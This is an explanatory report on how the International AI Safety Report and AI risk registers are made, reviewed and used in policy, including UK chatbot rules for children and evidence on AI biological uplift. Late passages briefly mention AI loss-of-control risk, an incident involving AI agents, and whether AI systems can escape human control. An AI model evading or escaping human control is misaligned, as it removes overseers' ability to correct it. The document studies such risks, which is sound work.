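# International AI safety reports and shared AI risk registers: how they are made and whether they inform policy

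## What the reports and registers are for

Since 2023 governments and researchers have tracked the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) with reports and lists. For the reports, a group of experts reviews the research every year or so and summarises it for policymakers. For the lists, a government department or a research group records risks one by one. The best-known report is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs with advice from the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations has since set up a scientific panel that also produces an annual report. The lists include the UK government's AI Risk Register and the AI Risk Repository, a free catalogue published by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

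### Basic terms

The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, which means AI models and systems, such as chatbots like ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of task, including writing, coding and answering questions. It does not cover narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess or only ranks search results.

In the report's 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A chatbot inventing a book title is common and mostly harmless, while one helping a novice make a biological weapon may be unlikely but would cause enormous harm. The report defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. By these definitions, many entries in published lists of "AI risks" are hazards, because nobody has yet estimated how likely they are.

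An assessment report is a periodic document in which experts summarise and weigh existing research for policymakers. A risk register is a maintained list of risks, each with a description and, in the full form, a likelihood, an impact, planned responses and an owner, the department or person responsible for responding. Registers long predate concern about AI, and firms in many industries keep them, sometimes because a regulator requires it. A risk repository is a public catalogue of risks that researchers have collected from published sources, usually without scores or owners. An incident database is a record of harms or near misses that have already happened.

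The term "risk register" is used in different ways. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, describe a register as a kind of "repository". Whether the list assigns owners and priorities to its risks matters more than what it is called.

Each instrument records different information about a risk, such as the risk that people may become emotionally dependent on chatbots. An assessment report covers the studies for and against, with a judgement of how much they prove. MIT's repository lists the risk under "overreliance and unsafe use", with a link to each publication that raised it. An incident database would hold individual cases, each with a date and a product. A full register entry would give the risk's likelihood, its impact and the department responsible for acting on it.

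| Instrument | Question answered | Maker | Main readers | How often revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment report | What does the research show, and how firm is it? | Independent experts, with backing from governments or the UN | Ministers, officials and diplomats | About once a year |
| Risk register | Which risks come first, and who must respond? | A government department, regulator or company | The officials or managers who must act | Continuously, in principle |
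| Risk repository | Which risks have authors described? | Researchers | Researchers, developers, auditors and policymakers | From time to time, as new publications appear |
| Incident database | What has already gone wrong? | Non-profit groups and international organisations | Researchers, developers and regulators | As cases come in |

### The evidence dilemma

Officials want these instruments because they often have to make decisions about AI before the research is done. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Governments risk acting badly if they move before the evidence is firm, and acting too late if they wait. Every new technology poses some version of this problem, but Bengio and colleagues argue that it is harder with general-purpose AI because the best systems improve from month to month while a major law takes years to draft and pass, and because developers hold much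 of the relevant data and do not share it.

The UK government faced the dilemma in 2026 when it considered restricting children's use of chatbots. *Growing up in the online world*, a consultation it opened in March, asked the public whether AI chatbots should have a minimum age, or whether children should lose access to some of their features. Ministers conceded that evidence on the risks of generative AI for children was "still emerging". They also cited a 2025 review by British academics, led by Professor Amy Orben, which found a lack of good causal evidence linking children's mental health to social media, smartphones or AI chatbots. The reviewers added that a causal link might still exist, since studies do find associations.

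The International AI Safety Report, published the month before, could not have settled the matter. Bengio and colleagues described the evidence on AI companions, which are chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, as mixed. In some studies, heavy use was linked to more loneliness and dependence. In others, chatbots made people less lonely, and at least one study found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The link between heavy use and loneliness is hard to interpret because people who are already vulnerable tend to use AI more heavily, so the loneliness may come first. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment, but outside researchers have little access to the conversations behind that estimate.

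A study that followed children for long enough to separate cause from effect would take years, and many children who now use chatbots would be adults before it finished. The consultation document also quoted a survey by Internet Matters, a British charity, in which 64% of children aged 9 to 17 used AI chatbots. Of those users, 12% said one reason was that they had no one else to talk to.

In July, ministers announced that chatbots would have to impose regular breaks on all users under 18. The announcement came in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the formal response to the consultation. Ministers said they would work out the length and frequency of the breaks with experts, including a scientific panel under Professor Russell Viner. Their case for the rule rested heavily on the consultation responses. More than 116,000 people had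 responded, and 80% of those who answered the full questionnaire saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. This is good evidence of public concern, but it is weak evidence of harm because people choose whether to answer a consultation, and it has no bearing on whether breaks work.

The September version of the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) on the new rules still included the breaks. Two months later, the communications regulator Ofcom reported in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that eight in 10 children used chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults.

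So the government committed to a rule first and left the numbers in it for later. That seems reasonable for a measure this mild. If the breaks turn out to be useless, they will have irritated children somewhat, but the greater harm would be that everyone considers the problem dealt with. This is close to Bengio and colleagues' warning that early action can entrench ineffective measures. A complete ban on chatbots for children would have been much riskier on the same evidence.

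The same department had earlier leaned the other way. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024), ministers of the previous government accepted that every country would eventually need binding rules on AI. They declined to legislate yet, arguing that acting before they properly understood the risks would lose the country some of the benefits and leave it less able to adapt. In both cases ministers had to judge which mistake would be worse. An assessment report can show them which questions the research has and has not settled, but they still have to make that judgement themselves.

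### Where the instruments came from

The reports are modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. In 2023 several people proposed an equivalent for AI. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) summarised their version in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, published on 27 October, days before the first international summit on AI safety. They wanted a standing organisation of international experts to regularly evaluate what AI could do, where it was heading and what risks it posed. It would have no power to regulate and at first would only establish facts. They argued that keeping it away from policymaking would help it earn governments' trust.

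Besides summarising research, the panel would help to produce measures of AI progress where no agreed ones existed. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that developers would feel able to share detailed information. This protection addresses the central evidence problem, which is that developers know things about their systems that nobody has published. But it is in tension with the plan's demand for independence from commercial bias, and two of the plan's seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time. The plan left funding and governance for further discussion.

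Governments set up something more modest. The UK hosted the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement from that September, lists a shared understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI as the first of the summit's five objectives. At the summit, ministers unveiled a "State of the Science" report. By February 2024 it had become the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, with guiding principles that drew on the IPCC's practice, according to the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report, and the second in February 2026. Its writers synthesise existing research, but they have neither the standing organisation that Suleyman and colleagues proposed nor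 its task of producing new measures.

The same department introduced the UK's AI Risk Register in the same months of 2023. The September statement to Parliament also announced a new central team to identify, measure and monitor AI risks and to look for gaps in the government's approach. A year later the minister Feryal Clark confirmed that this team maintained the register. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, Clark (2024) said that the register covers individual risks to national security, the economy and society, and helps the government make them less likely and less damaging.

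The MIT researchers released the first public repository in August 2024. By then many groups had published their own classifications of AI risk, and a newcomer had no easy way to see them together. The repository has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 classifications, according to the project's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

### Describing, ranking and assigning

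The work often called "tracking AI risk" involves three tasks, which are producing a shared description of the facts, ranking priorities and assigning responsibility. These tasks call for different people and different kinds of agreement.

The assessment reports describe the evidence. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, which allows governments that would never agree on a law to nominate people to comment on the same summary of the evidence. The reports sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. They do not rank these categories, but the choice of what to cover still implies some ranking. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities, and omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. Bengio and colleagues explain that other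 bodies, including the UN panel, consider the broader concerns. A minister who read only the 2026 edition could easily conclude that the omitted subjects mattered less.

Repositories and incident databases are also descriptive, but they cover less than they appear to. MIT's catalogue records what authors have written about, so the risks under a heading with a hundred entries may be no more dangerous than those under a heading with five. An incident database holds only what somebody noticed and reported, so it will tend to miss slow or hidden harms, and it cannot contain harms that have not happened yet. Counting the entries in either kind of list does not give a minister an order of priority.

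A register adds a ranking of risks. To rank them, officials need some estimate of each risk's likelihood and impact, and a view of what their country most wants to protect. Experts can help with the estimate, but what to protect is a political question, and a country that depends on banking may reasonably answer it differently from one that depends on farming.

Assigning responsibility for a risk also requires authority, and no international panel of scientists has authority over a national ministry. In a 2024 written answer, reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it was working with "risk owning departments", agencies and regulators to prepare for the risks on its register. It expected the register to help officials find risks that fall between the remits of two regulators, or across several, where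 existing rules might not work.

Chatbots are a good example of such a gap. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which applies to chatbots that let users share content with each other or that search the live internet. When the UK government opened its consultation in March 2026, a chatbot that did neither and answered only from its own model was outside the Act unless it could produce pornography. The medicines regulator can act on a chatbot if its makers claim it treats a mental health condition. A chatbot that offered a lonely teenager only friendship could therefore fall outside both regulators' remits. Ministers have since taken powers to extend the duties on illegal content to every chatbot, but those duties don't cover friendship, which is legal. A review of the studies on loneliness would not have found this gap, because somebody has to go through a list of risks and try to name who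 is responsible for each one.

The department also hoped in 2024 that its register would be a "single source of truth" for regulators, government departments and outside groups. One document would then have to do all three jobs, and they conflict. A description of the facts benefits from being public because outsiders can correct it, but most governments would rather keep private a list of the country's weak points that names the officials who have yet to fix them.

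## How the International AI Safety Report is commissioned, written and reviewed

Thirty governments agreed to support the International AI Safety Report, but the UK alone commissioned it and supplies most of its support staff. On 2 November 2023, the chair of the Bletchley Park summit announced that the countries present would back an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the most advanced AI. The UK, as host, had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and already sat on a UN scientific advisory body. The summit set up no organisation to run the report, so the practical work fell to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

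### From the mandate to the final text

The 2026 edition took about a year to make. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, the lead writer and scientific lead of the previous edition, advised Bengio on planning it between February and July 2025. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. They worked with three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other contributors. Most of these 33 people work at universities, think tanks or non-profit research groups, and none lists an AI developer as an employer.

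Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts on their own subjects. The team then assembled a consolidated draft and sent it to three groups:

- the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are the nominees of countries and international organisations;
- the Senior Advisers, 24 prominent researchers who include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu;
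- representatives of companies and civil society organisations.

The writers and Bengio considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". None of the three groups could veto a sentence. The team considered research published before December 2025, and the edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the AI summit in India.

The panel's members have varied professional backgrounds. In July 2025, according to the list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Brazil's nominee was a computer science professor, the United States' was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and Japan's was the chief technology officer of Sony. Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone. The UK government also expects members to promote the findings in their own countries. This conflicts slightly with their role as reviewers, since people who will have to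 promote a text have a reason to want one that their government likes.

Some nominees pass on contributions from other researchers as well as giving their own opinion. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, works for the funding agency Research Ireland. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe described the role as a conduit between the report's team and Ireland's AI researchers, and named three academics who had contributed that way.

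### The rules of February 2024

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the formal principles and procedures. Writers must use only high-quality sources, state where experts agree, and present disagreements objectively. The process should be open to the public, except where governments need confidentiality. Writers must also stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. This last rule seems to have come from the governments. In a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the report avoids recommendations "as requested".

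Under the procedures, the Chair makes the final decisions on what the report covers, who writes it and how it is worded, while the panel only advises. The secretariat, which is the support office, advises the Chair on whom to recruit as writers, collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises on making the text suitable for policymakers.

The panel should meet at least twice while each report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding. If members disagree about the content, the Chair and the secretariat try to help them reach consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still object may have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

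This differs from the practice of the IPCC, the climate panel, where government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. When the UN was designing its own AI panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, suggested something in between. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could amend the language of the panel's report by a two-thirds majority, which the group hoped would encourage political support.

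Because the Chair has the last word, no government can delete a finding it dislikes, and the team can finish a report in a year. But no government has endorsed the findings either, so a minister can ignore them without contradicting anything the country has signed. The report also depends heavily on one person's judgement.

#### Whether anyone has revised the rules

The procedures formally apply only to the interim report of May 2024 and the first full edition of January 2025. They call for a review and an update before any further report, but no such update appears on the government's website. The change log in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) lists one amendment since February 2024, a new list of panel members in July 2025. Unless the team agreed new rules and published them elsewhere, it produced the 2026 edition under procedures written for the two earlier reports.

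It has also become less clear who has the final say. The 2024 procedures give it to the Chair, but both full editions state that the experts writing the report, led by the Chair, collectively had full discretion over its content. The two descriptions are reasonably consistent if the Chair seldom overrules the writers, but they don't specify who decides when the Chair and the writers disagree.

#### Whether anyone has dissented

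One panel member, Seoighe, has used the right to dissent in print. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), has a page headed "Differing views", and both entries are Seoighe's. In the first, Seoighe objected that the tone was "excessively negative", fearing that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did and that policymakers would therefore take less notice. In the second, Seoighe asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

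Neither full edition has such a page, so any later dissent would have to be in a footnote. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the January 2025 edition, says that its contributors continue to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". Members probably now settle their objections during drafting. Seoighe told Silicon Republic that Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts and that the team had dealt with the point in later versions. That is a good outcome for Ireland, but outsiders can no longer see which country objected to what.

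#### Disclosure of interests

The principles also call for openness about contributors' interests. The editions list the employers of the writers and advisers, and the first two note that one Senior Adviser, Pascale Fung, had since taken a job at Meta. The interim report's reference list puts an asterisk beside any source published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at AI companies. The 2026 edition also uses asterisks.

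The contributor lists give people's employers but not their shares, consulting fees or research grants. The 2026 edition also thanks about 70 informal reviewers by name without giving their employers. Medical journals routinely ask authors to declare payments from drug companies, and it would be reasonable to ask the same of contributors to a report that assesses evidence from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

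### The three editions compared

The figures below come from each edition's lists of contributors and contents, except the number of countries for 2026, which comes from Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The page counts exclude references, which take up a large part of every edition.

| | May 2024 (interim) | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
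| Experts contributing | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Nominating bodies | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| Companies reviewing drafts | None, by choice | 14 | 18 |
| Civil society reviewers | A few | 19 | 30 |
| Scope | General-purpose AI, broad range of risks | The same, with more on open-weight models | General-purpose AI, "emerging risks" only |
| Sections on particular risks | 13 | 13 | 8 |
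| Pages before the references | 90 | 229 | 156 |
| Page for differing views | Yes | No | No |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich countries. Open-weight models are models that their developers let anyone download and run. The United States, which had withdrawn its support, is the country missing in 2026.

The team had about six months to write the interim report, and Bengio wrote in a closing note that the lack of time had left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". The first full edition was more than twice as long. The UK had planned to publish it by the end of 2024, but it appeared in late January 2025. The 2026 edition is about a third shorter than the first full edition. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing by a British research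 institute.

### Why the 2026 edition covers fewer risks

The Chair decides the scope, and Bengio narrowed it after "extensive consultation", according to the foreword. Bias, environmental impacts, privacy, copyright, the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, and the gap between countries in AI research no longer have their own sections. The report gained a section on how AI affects people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

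Bengio and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest, so careful analysis is most useful for risks that come with the newest capabilities. They also note that they left the broader concerns to bodies such as the UN panel. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, had recommended much the same division of labour eighteen months earlier. They wanted a UN process for the wider effects of AI and a separate annual report, led by independent scientists, on the risks of advanced systems. They argued that this report needed to be faster and more technical than the UN could manage.

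One problem with the choice was timing. The UN General Assembly created its panel on 26 August 2025, after planning for the 2026 edition had ended. The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, five months after the 2026 edition came out. During those months, governments had no current edition of either report to consult on bias or privacy. The UN report covered seven areas, including environmental implications and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), but none of the seven has copyright in its title.

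The dividing line is also hard to justify on its own terms. Training and running the most capable models takes enormous data centres, so their demand for electricity seems to arise at the frontier of AI capabilities at least as clearly as job losses do. Yet the report kept its section on the labour market and dropped the one on the environment. Under the principles of February 2024, writers should also be comprehensive about the risks of whichever AI systems are in scope. The report still covers general-purpose AI, but its list of risks is now shorter.

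Bengio had earlier widened the report's scope. In his closing note to the interim report, he promised that the next edition would include more on the environment and unequal access to AI. The 2025 edition had sections on the environment and the AI research gap.

When the report drops a subject, the writing team also loses people who know about it. Tobin South led the privacy sections of the 2025 edition and Shayne Longpre led the copyright section, according to the MIT Media Lab notice *International AI Safety Report*. Neither is a writer of the 2026 edition, although South is one of its informal reviewers. If a later Chair wanted to bring these subjects back, the team would have to recruit again and catch up on the research it had missed.

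Market concentration is perhaps the strangest omission from the 2026 edition. The previous edition gave the subject its own section. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio complained in an interview with Transformer, an online publication about AI, that people pay too little attention to the ways AI could create or protect monopolies (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

On balance the narrower scope is defensible, since a team that rewrites its report every year cannot cover everything well. But the report could easily have included a few pages directing readers to the best existing reviews of the omitted subjects. Readers would then have been less likely to assume that those subjects were left out because they are less important, rather than because other reviews cover them.

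### Government and company influence

Industry and governments had some influence on the report's content, but it seems that neither could dictate it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for that edition, mentions "valuable input" from industry leaders, which the writers included where they saw a need. Government nominees also commented on drafts, and Ireland's objections led to changes. The page's statement that "There was no industry or government influence over the content" therefore can't be literally true. However, the Chair had the final say, and Bengio stated in the interim report that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists.

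#### The secretariat and ownership

Of the 14 secretariat members named in the 2026 edition, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), which is part of the government that commissioned the report. The other five work at Mila, the Quebec AI research institute founded by Bengio, the report's Chair. These affiliations could affect the report's content because the secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.

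The UK institute's other work complicates its role, because its staff test AI models and publish research on their safety, which is the sort of evidence that the report's writers have to weigh. In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute listed the interim report among its own "products", alongside Inspect, its software for testing AI models. Outsiders can easily get the same impression. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Ali's article for Princeton University, which had several contributors to the 2025 edition, called that edition "a recently released U.K. government report".

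The British Crown also owns the copyright, but the UK publishes the report under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it. Still, officials in a country that distrusts the UK could cite the copyright notice as a reason to dismiss the report.

#### Company review of drafts

Bengio's view of company involvement changed within a year. For the interim report, the team "intentionally excluded" private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. One exception was Japan's panel nominee, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, though Sony is not a leading developer of general-purpose AI. In his closing note, Bengio invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition, on the grounds that they drive most of the advances and also research ways to reduce the risks.

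Fourteen companies then reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The 2026 list of reviewers added OpenAI and no longer included Zhipu, the only Chinese developer on the 2025 list.

The practical case for letting companies comment is strong, because they know how their systems work, much of what they know is unpublished, and they can correct factual errors. But a company might question every unwelcome finding and leave the flattering ones alone, which could make the report as a whole more favorable to the industry even if each correction is accurate. The civil society reviewers may offset some of this pressure, although they include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies.

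Readers have no good way to tell whether such a drift has happened. The editions name the reviewing companies but do not publish their comments or the writers' replies. The IPCC publishes both once a report is finished. Publishing them for the AI report would take some clerical work and would address most of the suspicion.

Bengio's team gives AI companies a smaller role than the UN does. The UN's *Panel Members* lists the head of a Microsoft research laboratory in Kenya and a research leader at Google DeepMind among the 40 members of its scientific panel. Employees of AI developers comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report but do not write them.

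#### The Chair and the choice of writers

Bengio has strong public views on the report's subject. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, and the 2026 edition lists it among his affiliations. He also co-chairs the UN panel. In the UN press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), he said that an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents raised "serious questions" about how companies train such systems. A reader who thinks these fears are exaggerated might well ask whether Bengio, who has the final say on the report's wording, can be neutral.

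Bengio has responded by keeping the roles apart. In the interview with Transformer, he made some remarks explicitly as a researcher and not as Chair, including that he hoped countries would reach an international agreement. The choice of contributors is better evidence of balance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, worked on both full editions, Narayanan as a Senior Adviser and Kapoor as a writer. The text is also milder than Bengio's own warnings. The summary of the 2026 edition said that AI systems at the time were not capable of escaping human control, though they were improving in relevant ways.

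Having one person lead both international assessments is a separate problem. Governments will take any agreement between the two reports as confirmation, but it is weaker confirmation than if different people had led them.

The writers are also less international than the panel. Nearly all of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition work at North American or European institutions. The clear exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy based in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment researchers asked in 2024 for greater global inclusion and a wider range of sources. The team has since added reviewers such as the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia, but reviewers can only respond to what somebody else has chosen to write. (Carnegie is not a disinterested critic, having reviewed drafts of both full editions.)

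### Funding, a permanent home and the next edition

Little is public about how the report is funded. The UK funds its part of the secretariat by staffing it from a government institute. The opening pages of the three editions include no budget or information on whether the writers are paid. They mention only "the governments that have supported" the report's development, without specifying the support.

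In early 2025 the UK government said it had agreed with the participating countries to provide the report's secretariat until they settled on "a suitable long-term international home". They had not done so a year later, when the 2026 edition appeared. The secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

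The UN is an obvious candidate now that it has a scientific panel headed by the same person. A merger would spare experts from reviewing two long reports a year. But the Carnegie Endowment researchers warned that putting both kinds of assessment under one organisation could make the technical report slower and less focused. A merged report would also need the support of UN member states, and some that now have no say over the wording might want one.

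The UK government has said that future reports will appear on the project's own website, but it gave no dates. The full editions of 2025 and 2026 each came out shortly before an international AI summit, and the team published shorter Key Updates in between. A third edition in early 2027 would fit that pattern. Bengio's future as Chair is also uncertain, since the government's 2025 announcement confirmed him for that year only. Until the participating countries agree on a more permanent arrangement, each new edition depends on the UK's willingness to keep staffing it.

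## How the report judges evidence and expresses uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report has a short, published list of criteria for deciding which studies to trust. The only guidance on how firmly to word those studies' findings is a general instruction to present disagreements objectively, so readers often have to guess how sure the writers are.

### How a source gets in

The report can cite studies that have not been peer reviewed, meaning checked by other specialists before a journal publishes them. In the 2025 edition, Bengio said this was because AI research moves quickly. He listed the signs of a high-quality source as an original contribution, thorough use of the existing literature, fair discussion of objections, a clear and critical account of the methods, open admission of their limits, and influence on other scientists. Bommasani, a Stanford University researcher who helped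 write both full editions, gives a shorter version of this list in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025).

Accepting evidence that hasn't been peer reviewed makes sense in a field that moves this fast. Much of what outsiders know about the newest models comes from system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model and the tests they ran on it. Journals don't review these documents. A study published after a year of journal review would often describe a model that few people still used.

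The list has weaknesses, though. Most of the signs concern how well researchers write up their work, and none concerns the number of participants or whether anyone has repeated the result, so a careful account of a tiny experiment could pass. Influence takes time to build, which counts against new work by little-known researchers. The writers also don't publish verdicts on individual sources or a list of those they rejected. The introduction to the 2026 edition does not repeat the criteria, so it is unclear whether the writers still use them.

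In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a paper if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one, so readers can see which sources come from industry. The asterisk does not indicate the paper's quality.

Some industry papers have no asterisk. One is the 2021 paper on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, although nearly all its authors worked at the company. Another is the 2017 paper, mostly by Google researchers, that introduced the transformer, the design behind most chatbots. Both appeared in peer-reviewed venues, so the team seems to exempt reviewed papers, as it did in the interim report, although the new definition does not include this exemption. Frontier Model Forum documents have no asterisk either, presumably because the Forum, which Bengio and colleagues describe as an AI industry consortium,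 is not itself a for-profit company.

#### The comparison with medicine

Bommasani points out that other fields have more mature ways of deciding which evidence is credible enough for policy, such as the GRADE system in public health. Under GRADE, reviewers rate their certainty in each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Findings from randomised trials start at high, and findings from observational studies start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, contradict each other, have too few participants, or measure something other than the outcome that matters. They also lower it if they suspect that researchers have left negative results unpublished. They can raise it for a few reasons, such as a very large effect.

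The AI report's writers apply its criteria to individual papers, and only when choosing what to cite. A GRADE rating covers all the evidence behind a claim and is reported with the claim, so a doctor who reads only the summary of a guideline can see when a recommendation rests on low-certainty evidence.

Copying GRADE in full would probably work badly for AI. A trial with a 2024 model is only indirect evidence about a 2026 model, so reviewers would have to mark down most of the literature and rate nearly every finding as low or very low certainty. Arguments about how people might lose control of AI rest partly on theory, which GRADE does not cover. But the writers could rate just the main finding of each section on a similar scale, which would take little time.

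### Words and probabilities

The climate panel, the IPCC, gives its authors a fixed vocabulary for likelihood. The main terms are these:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC authors rate their confidence on a separate scale, from very low to very high. They choose a level based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far the studies and experts agree. They normally give a likelihood only where their confidence is high, and where it is lower they can report medium or low confidence alone. Bommasani values this vocabulary because it lets authors convey honest disagreement without forcing a consensus.

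The AI report has no equivalent of the IPCC's defined likelihood terms. Bengio and colleagues often use the word "likely", but their glossary does not define it. They write that general-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and also that risk management will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents. An IPCC author would have had to use different words for these claims, because the first is a forecast that could turn out wrong, while the second is close to certain, since plenty of incidents have already happened.

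The word "plausible" is even vaguer. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible both that AI progress will plateau by 2030 and that it will accelerate dramatically. They also report that some experts consider human extinction plausible. A reader could take the word to mean anything from a one-in-a-thousand chance to better than even.

The report describes the state of the evidence in prose rather than on a scale. Each risk section has a passage on evidence gaps. The introduction separates risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from those for which the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A table on cyberattacks comes closest to a rating. It lists the main types of attack, how each changed between 2024 and 2025, and whether AI contributed materially to the change. For one type, the writers judge that AI appears to have contributed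 but was probably less important than other causes.

This kind of prose can be more useful than a label, because it explains why the evidence is weak and what would improve it. But most of it appears deep in a long document, and many ministers will read only the executive summary.

### From the studies to the summary: biological misuse

The section on biological and chemical weapons shows how the summary handles uncertainty in the full text. Its central question is whether AI would help a novice make a biological weapon. Researchers try to answer this with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI model and with, for example, only the internet. Because the real task would be illegal and dangerous, they usually substitute harmless procedures that resemble it.

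Bengio and colleagues cite uplift studies with conflicting results. In Anthropic's tests for its Claude Opus 4 model, published in May 2025, AI models without the relevant safeguards gave people substantial help with substitute tasks related to acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI had found small effects or none, generally not statistically significant. Those studies tested older models with few participants, who may not have been typical of the people of concern. The Frontier Model Forum had helped fund a further study, but its results were not yet available.

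Other evidence comes from tests of knowledge. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. However, this was a question-and-answer test, and people who can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it.

Bengio and colleagues handle this material fairly in the body of the section. They call the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed", list the weaknesses of the older studies, and report the view of some experts that equipment, materials and practical skill remain serious obstacles. But they call the Anthropic work a "real-world" uplift study, which is too strong because its participants worked on substitute tasks.

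The wording changes as the text gets shorter:

| Part of the 2026 edition | What AI can do | Whether it helps novices | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section text | One model beat 94% of experts on a virology test | Mixed evidence: one clearly positive study, earlier ones with little or no effect | Yes, with asterisks |
| "Key information" at the head of the section | The same figure, and expert-level scores on many benchmarks | Substantial uncertainty, partly because uplift studies are difficult | None |
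| Executive summary | "expert-level laboratory instructions" | Developers could not exclude it | None |

The summary preserves two important facts. AI companies added safeguards because they could not rule out helping novices, and nobody knows how far material obstacles still hold people back.

However, the summary omits the uplift studies and the fact that they conflict. It cites the companies' precautions instead, which are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI called its safeguards a "precautionary approach" because it lacked definitive evidence, and Anthropic's testing had not shown that its model had reached the relevant threshold either. Each company was responding to its own uncertainty, but a reader could easily take their precautions as several confirmations of the danger.

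The asterisks vanish too, because the summary has no references. This matters a good deal here because the study with the clearest positive result came from an AI company, as did all the sources for the section's graph of rising benchmark scores. A minister ought to know that, even though it is hard to say which way it would bias the results, since a company may want its model to seem powerful as well as safe.

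A GRADE-style rating would have fixed most of this. Reviewers would probably have rated the finding "low certainty" because the Anthropic study used substitute tasks, its results conflicted with earlier studies, and its writers call for larger studies to confirm them. That rating would not have been a reason for ministers to ignore the risk, because weak evidence of a possible catastrophe can still justify precautions.

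### Evidence synthesis and scientific consensus

The uplift studies also raise the question of who should settle such disagreements. Bommasani distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. Synthesis means gathering existing studies, weighing them and explaining them to policymakers. Consensus is the general agreement that experts in a field reach as rigorous evidence accumulates. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but argues that no established body forms consensus.

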